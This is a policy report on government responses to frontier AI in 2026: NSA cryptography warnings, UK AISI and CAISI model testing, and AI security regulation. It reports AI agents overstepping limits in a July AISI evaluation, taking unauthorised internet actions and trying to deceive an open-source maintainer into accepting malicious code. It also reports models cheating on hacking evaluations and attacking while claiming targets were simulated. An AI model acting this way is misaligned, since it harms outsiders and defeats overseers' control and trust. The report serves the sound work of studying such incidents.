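On 2 December the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It mentioned the companies' discoveries and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency also asked operators to find and remove unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).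 It had earlier set a deadline of 1 January for these systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, backed the call to upgrade. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

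None of the official statements named the weak algorithms, so outsiders guessed. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which does much the same job with shorter keys, were at risk. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, examined which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that common 256-bit curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use when an attack is impractical.

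These inferences and hearsay may be right, but a company with a limited budget can't safely use them to decide which systems to replace first. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement on 3 December that also named no algorithms. Soghoian fears that organisations with so little information will rush their upgrades and cause failures. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and he wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them speak.

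### The reported request to pause

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report based on people familiar with the matter. They said that the NSA had asked the two companies to stop cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. No official document confirms the request.

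In a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters' two unnamed sources added that Google had paused its work too and that the NSA had sent the companies proposed rules. The rules would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research, make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses with AI, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements or how it would enforce them.

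Axios gave a slightly different account. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked for the pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. VandeHei also wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The three news reports agree that someone in government asked for a pause, though they may share some sources.

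The companies' statements are consistent with these reports but don't confirm them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when". The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause, but it says, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

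On 8 December the NSA responded to the reports by telling Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports." It said it was working with the companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting their models, research and people. Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) treats this as a rebuttal of the pause reports. But in the quoted statement the NSA denies a broad claim about technology, which it could consistently do after asking for a pause in one field.

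### Scrutiny of unreleased models

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, although he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem looked smart.

The report doesn't identify the models, the companies, the legal basis or its source for this claim. "Pulled back" could mean anything from a delay of a few days to a cancelled release. The claim is plausible because the government had openly intervened twice that summer, when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its new models. Those cases show that officials were willing to intervene, but not that the NSA did so in others.

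Secret scrutiny has some advantages. The NSA employs code-breakers whom few other agencies could match, and a company may be more willing to show it dangerous results if no rival will hear of them. If officials explained publicly why they stopped a model, they might also tell an attacker what the model can do.

If the report is accurate, though, a developer that has never had a model refused can't learn what the agency objects to. Other companies can't copy precautions they haven't heard of, and Congress will struggle to tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The government could publish the number of models it delayed and the general kind of danger each posed without revealing any capability, which would at least let outsiders judge whether the practice is rare.

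### Careful disclosure or a pause

Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* on 4 December 2026. She supports responsible disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess and repair them. She also welcomes closer coordination among AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it.

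Her first reason is that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, the flaws will remain, and engineers may choose replacements without knowing their limits. She also argues that no one can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. The company may gain from greater interest in cryptography, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that.

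In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would hurt national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, since nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

The case for delay starts with the years it takes to replace encryption. A company can patch a browser within days, but replacing encryption means changing servers, phones, payment terminals and industrial equipment from many suppliers. An AI company that finds a better attack during those years has something worth stealing, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could take it. Ding's theft at Google shows that an employee can copy valuable files for months unnoticed, and a mathematical idea may be much easier to take than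 a chip design.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to compare a pause with a faster upgrade. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an upgrade will take, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers who record the data will be able to read some of it while it must still be secret.

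Suppose, with invented figures, that hospital records must stay secret for ten years, upgrading the encryption takes two years, and the attack arrives in eight. The last records sent under the old encryption need protection until year 12, so they are exposed for four years. A pause that delays the attack by three months shortens that exposure by three months, while finishing the upgrade a year early shortens it by a year.

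How long a pause delays an attack depends on foreign rivals. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese researchers are looking for the same weaknesses with similar skill, a pause delays an attack by about three months at most. The delay could be longer if they lack the specialists or the computing power, or if they would otherwise have stolen the attack.

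Every rival also learned from the public warning that there was something to find, and Valsorda got clues from the guidance about where to look. The government could hardly have avoided this if it wanted people to upgrade, but these disclosures make secrecy about the details less valuable each month.

Goldwasser's position seems the better general rule. Companies can withhold a dangerous attack for a fixed period and guard it closely while continuing to test replacement systems. A pause is easier to defend for work that would turn a theoretical weakness into a practical attack on encryption still in use, but it makes little sense for candidates such as HAWK, where finding a flaw early endangers nobody.

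### What changed between the two disputes

In the 1970s academics invented new forms of encryption, and keeping them secret would mainly have helped the NSA go on reading other people's messages. In 2026 companies used AI to find weaknesses in encryption that the United States depends on. The NSA's warning asked people to adopt stronger protection, which is hard to explain if the agency only wanted to keep eavesdropping.

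The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether it did, but accepts that only people with access to classified information can answer. There is a British precedent. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's counterpart, discovered the essentials of public-key encryption, including the method behind RSA, between 1970 and 1974. The government did not reveal this until 1997.

The legal authority behind the 2026 request is less clear than in 1978. Davida and Nicolai received orders under a named statute and could challenge them publicly. That statute applies to patent applications, so it poses little risk to a company that files none. Officials also can't normally classify mathematics that a company developed with its own money. They could try export controls on unpublished findings, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, but nobody has said publicly that they threatened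 to. Reuters notes that clearance rules would be the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption.

Academics could refuse more easily than companies can. A tenured professor who ignored the 1981 plan risked little, and the NSA would have had to persuade hundreds of authors one by one. In 2026 the agency needed the agreement of about three companies, each of which wants government contracts and permission to sell abroad. Xerox was in a similar position in 1989 and gave way, although it had no legal duty to. The companies' researchers have even less choice, because their employers decide whether to publish.

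The 1981 plan also gave authors written reasons and an outside committee. A similar panel of cryptographers with security clearances, some from universities, could judge whether a particular finding needs secrecy and for how long. That would answer part of Davida's objection, because the agency would no longer be the only one to judge whether its fears are justified.

People outside the United States learned far more from the earlier discoveries. MIT eventually mailed the RSA paper to readers around the world, and Shamir, one of its three authors, was Israeli. The companies' joint statement in 2026 mentions reporting only to the US government. British officials confirmed on 3 December that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use, according to a Register report quoted by Tsai. The statements name no other government that received the details, although banks and hospitals everywhere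 use the same algorithms.

The proposed clearances could also exclude the companies' foreign employees. American developers employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve the work for US staff. According to a source in Geo News, the government might classify discoveries made by some non-American cryptographers and then forbid those researchers to read them.

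## Government testers: the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart

The British government tests AI models more openly than the NSA reportedly does. Its testing body, UK AISI, can't demand access to a model, fine the developer or block a launch, but companies let it test their models before release. It earned this access by hiring people skilled enough to test the models and publishing results that security experts elsewhere found useful.

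### Origin, new name and staff

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

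In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The work changed less than the name suggests, because the institute had already tested models' hacking, chemical and biological abilities in its first year, and in 2026 its blog still covered subjects such as chatbots that flatter their users.

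The UK government has backed the institute with £360 million. Its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

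### What companies let it see

By early 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. Late that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute says it had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added one with Microsoft in May 2026.

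Developers let the institute switch off some safeguards so that it can measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. It has also tested the monitors that companies use to watch their models. But the companies don't tell its researchers how the models were trained. The researchers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but will find it harder to explain where the ability came from or to be sure that a model lacks it.

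Deeper access would help, but it would also increase the risk of theft. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on this problem for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Google, which has an interest in the terms of outside access to its models, supported the project.

Companies get expert testing in return. The institute's staff told The New York Times that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They report such problems to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the institute what it has done.

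The institute needs companies' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Its publications suggest that it doesn't always give in to this pressure. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let it test the next model before release, six weeks later.

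A good reputation also brings earlier access to models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the market in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, when most outsiders had only Anthropic's own account of what it could do.

### The December 2026 test

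On 1 December the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that follows many good security practices. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy has no weak path deliberately left for models to find.

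The main earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | The Last Ones | Never finished; averaged 16 of 32 steps |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | The Last Ones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; averaged 22 steps |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
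| **GPT-6 Astra** | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the UK AI Security Institute, said his team had expected the test network "to hold for a lot longer".

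Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. In the median run, an alert security team at a real company would have had up to 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. These conditions don't explain the gap between the models, though, because Sol also had its safeguards off and faced an undefended network, and it never succeeded.

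The institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Results from a single simulated network are better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

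The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model later that month with the Critical rating. The public did not see the institute's results until December. If the testers had thought the launch unsafe, they would have had a few days to persuade OpenAI not to go ahead, but no power to block the launch.

They had more influence over defenders. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many British companies already take advice from the NCSC, so it can get their boards to discuss a laboratory result.

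Real-world cyberattacks had not kept pace with the test scores, at least by the autumn. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

### The institute's own incident

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models can't be ranked reliably from these counts, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

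In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but accepted that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it in those cases had depended on people being vigilant.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so nothing had escaped from a test environment. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

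The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute published its account in August.

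The institute responded well by the standards it encourages companies to meet. It found the problem before any victim reported it, whereas Hugging Face had noticed OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. It gave the number of runs and actions, named the models and listed its own mistakes.

The institute's precautions were worse than its response. On 21 July, four days before its agents began misbehaving, OpenAI admitted its own role in the Hugging Face attack, and the institute reported that models had cheated in all of the institute's own hacking evaluations. The institute's guidelines recommend fitting the controls to each test, and it already restricted network access in every evaluation except this one. It also had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and the alert came three days late from general security monitoring. The institute wrote that it had once judged open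 internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

Companies had made similar mistakes. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. The institute, though a government body, had the same weakness as the rest of the field, and it had to learn from its own incident even though OpenAI's had happened first.

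The institute then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. The institute resumed most of its work that week.

It also studied why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the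 model seems to believe that nothing is real.

All of this came from the institute investigating itself. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope. If the institute can veto questions, the review will have the same weakness as METR's inquiry at OpenAI.

### CAISI's mandate and money

The American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), now that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

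CAISI has a commercial role that UK AISI lacks. In March 2026 its stated aims included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China, as well as protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). It is also industry's main contact in the US government for testing. A company may speak more freely to a body that wants it to succeed, but outsiders have more reason to question a favourable test result.

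The agreements are voluntary in both the UK and the US. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the US administration's priorities.

CAISI has much less money. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for the job. Britain's £360 million appears to cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large on any reading. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI in law, thought it needed close to $100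 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI's freedom to publish is also less certain. On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026)). If there was such an order, it did not cover everything, since CAISI later published assessments of GLM-5.3 and, jointly with UK AISI, of Kimi K3. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so CAISI could test them without a developer's permission, and the results could not embarrass an American company.

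CAISI's guidance may be its most useful product for other testers. NIST lists practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which both OpenAI and UK AISI lost control of agents. CAISI also helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate the AI that agencies use.

### Cooperation among testing institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have created similar bodies. UK AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff. It also has partnerships with France, Canada, Germany and Australia. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to advise the government, which opened its own institute the next year.

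An international network of institutes works on common methods. It ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026. Since 2024, UK AISI has provided Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free so that new institutes do not have to build their own.

Government testers can share methods more easily than models, because a developer that gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model has not agreed to let Canada or Japan see it. The joint test of Kimi K3 avoided this problem because anyone could download the weights. For closed models, a smaller country still has to negotiate its own access or rely on what the British and Americans publish.

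### Weaknesses in government's own systems

The British government advises companies on security, and it also has to protect outdated computer systems of its own. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that departments were running at least 228 of them. One in three government cybersecurity posts in 2023–24 was vacant or held by temporary staff.

British departments have begun to use advanced models to search their own systems for security flaws. By June 2026 they had found and patched more than 400 in a series of AI hackathons (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). In December the government announced that Project Dromos, a larger trial, had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments. The findings prompted new spending on cyber defence (Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*). Such a total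 is a poor measure of how serious the flaws were, and it partly reflects how hard people looked. But criminals with a similar model could have found many of them.

Governments depend heavily on contractors. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, recalls that the Biden administration accepted "free" security upgrades from technology companies after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. The Trump administration was doing much the same with AI. A free product lets an agency avoid a slow purchasing process, but replacing it can be expensive once staff rely on it.

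The checks on these suppliers are weak. An early round of cuts under President Trump hit the small office that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Suppliers also pay the outside assessors who verify their claims, which gives the assessors a reason not to be too strict.

Classified networks are harder for outsiders to reach, but they are also harder to test because staff can't simply connect a commercial model to them and everyone involved needs a clearance. Isolation doesn't make the software secure, as the US government learned in June when an Anthropic model found flaws in classified systems.

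Slow procurement makes all these problems worse. If an agency takes a year to buy a security product, it would have written the requirements for a December 2026 delivery in December 2025, before any model had finished even UK AISI's weakly defended test network.

### What the state adds and what it keeps to itself

AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. Testers who know where foreign hackers or weapons programmes are struggling can judge which of a model's abilities would help those groups most. UK AISI works closely enough with the intelligence agencies to use such information, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ.

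The state can also vet staff thoroughly and put sensitive work in secure buildings. These advantages help only if the testers use them. Security clearances for every employee would not have prevented the July incident, which took place on a research system with open internet access.

Pay is a more lasting problem. Some staff describe their time at UK AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Those who return to industry take useful habits with them, as graduates do. But the institute has to replace people who know its methods, and a tester who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Higher salaries would help, though no government is likely to match what frontier developers offer.

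UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. It has good reason to withhold a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. But when it tells only one developer about a flaw, a smaller company whose model has the same flaw may never hear of it, and academics can't check the finding.

Accounts of failed precautions are safer to publish than accounts of flaws. Other testers can learn from the institute's reports on its July incident which controls were missing and what the institute installed afterwards. A university laboratory could copy the live monitoring and the limits on internet access without learning how to attack anyone.

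## What governments can require: laws, procurement and voluntary accords

UK AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, but governments have stronger tools. A legislature can impose legal duties on companies and penalize those that don't meet them. A government can also make security a condition of its contracts, or persuade companies to make promises, which they can later drop. At the end of 2026, the European Union relied mainly on legal duties, while the US federal government relied mainly on promises.

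### Lessons from regulated industries

American law and industry bodies already impose security rules on several dangerous or sensitive businesses. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares seven sets of these rules. They cover chemical plants, nuclear power stations, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified information held by contractors, and other sensitive defence information they hold. The study also draws on FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

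The rules exist for different reasons. One careless company can bring down a shared electricity grid or expose everyone's card payments. A disaster at a nuclear or chemical plant would mostly hurt outsiders, so the owner has too little reason to prevent it. Contractors and hospitals hold other people's secrets. Frontier AI shares something with all of these industries, but the stolen model in the earlier example is most like the chemical plant, because its developer bears only a small part of the loss.

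RAND found that such rules need four elements to work, and that compliance suffers when any of them is weak.

| Element | What it involves | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutional capacity** | Legal authority, money and experts | Some electricity companies did not fully follow the industry's voluntary standards, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |
| **Requirements** | Clear rules about what to protect and how well | Officials did not update cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years |
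| **Verification** | Audits, inspections, tests and reports | Defence contractors vouched for themselves until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic controls |
| **Enforcement** | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, bad publicity | The law behind the chemical rules expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce them |

Given CAISI's small budget, one worry is that the government would lack the capacity to enforce rules on AI. The office that enforces the health privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 investigators to cover more than a million organisations. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, though, and could get to know each of them well.

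Regulators also have to choose between prescribing a measure and prescribing a result. A rule that every site needs a fence is easy to check, but it makes little sense for one building with dangerous chemicals on an open university campus. Requiring sites to keep intruders from reaching the chemicals also works there, but inspectors need more skill to judge compliance. RAND would combine the two approaches for AI, with fixed basic controls and broader goals for protection against states.

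The study is better evidence about compliance than about security. Little public data exists on how well the regulated companies resisted attacks, so the researchers could not say which rules protected people best. They interviewed 17 people in early 2025, few of whom worked for AI companies at the time.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern AI security. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements.

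| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards enforced by government** | High | High | High |
| **Authorisation to supply federal agencies** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Certification by an industry body** | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| **Self-regulation with government help** | Low | Low | None imposed |

Under the first model, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator. Developers would have to report serious breaches within 72 hours, and those with the most powerful models would face inspections and test attacks by government staff. A company that failed an audit would first get a repair plan and a deadline. If it ignored them, fines could start at $100,000 and rise to $10 million or more for the worst failures, with further fines added daily. The regulator could also halt training.

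The second model would use the government's power as a customer. In the third, companies would write common standards and certify one another through a consortium. This model is weak because a company could leave and suffer only some damage to its reputation. The payment card industry manages its own rules, but RAND notes that even industry-led schemes have relied on powers authorised by government, which an AI consortium would not have. The fourth model would leave companies to regulate themselves while the government shares intelligence, tests their defences and helps to vet staff.

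The choice depends mainly on how much harm people expect from a stolen or misused AI model. They will accept the burden of the first approach if they expect a catastrophe, but not if they expect ordinary commercial losses.

### Europe's duty to protect the most capable models

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to RAND's first model. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this class have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give these models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity, though the Act does not define "adequate".

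A code of practice from July 2025 fills part of the gap. Companies that sign it must list the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others they should expect given their model's abilities. Protection against the first two groups is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. A developer has to plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects an attack from one, though the maker of a leading model could hardly claim not to. The security commitments do not apply to a model weaker than one that anybody can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

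OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

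The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By RAND's test, the law is strong on authority and penalties but weaker on verification, because companies largely assess themselves unless the office intervenes.

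The Act also covers models placed on the European market, so it gives officials much less power over models that developers withhold. Despite the Act's large fines, the Commission had to negotiate for access to Mythos. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed that it would get access through an agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

### Which incidents companies must report

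California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of their unreleased weights. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours.

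The thresholds are high. Booth summarises both laws as covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. California's slightly wider definition also includes theft of model weights or loss of control if either causes a death or an injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

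The European code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm and allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would have set a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four triggers required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Incident | California | European code | FRONTIER Act, July version |
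|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face** | No, because nobody was hurt | Probably | Yes, as loss of control |
| **Outsiders use Mythos Preview through a contractor** | No | Unclear | No, because they did not reach the weights |
| **A thief copies a model's weights and no injury follows (invented case)** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Linwei Ding copies Google's chip designs** | No | Probably not | No |

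A lawyer could argue that California's deception clause covers the Hugging Face attack, but would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The Ding case falls outside all these rules because it involved documents, and the rules cover only models and their weights. The reporting duty also falls only on developers, so a tester such as UK AISI would not have to report anything even if the rules applied in Britain.

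Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI told Booth that only the most serious incidents would reach the authorities. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker text the governor signed.

A high reporting threshold spares a small state office hundreds of minor reports that it couldn't study. But theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and serious enough to report even if nobody has yet been hurt, because the thief may have the model for months before anyone is.

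### The White House Accord

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

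The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company then agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

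The accord's dates make its promises easier to check, since journalists can ask in January who the auditors are. But the auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and may have useful information about foreign threats, but the accord gives him no power to fine a company that misses a deadline.

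In an earlier set of promises, made in July 2023, seven companies, including Google, told the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). By then Ding had already been copying Google's files for about a year. Google caught a later upload that December, but outsiders had no way to tell whether the promise had changed Google's safeguards.

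Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Voluntary review with compulsory effects

President Trump's order of 2 June on pre-release access to models is also voluntary and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other federal actions since April amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Companies now have reason to treat federal requests as more than voluntary, and the title of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) accordingly includes the phrase "mandatory implications".

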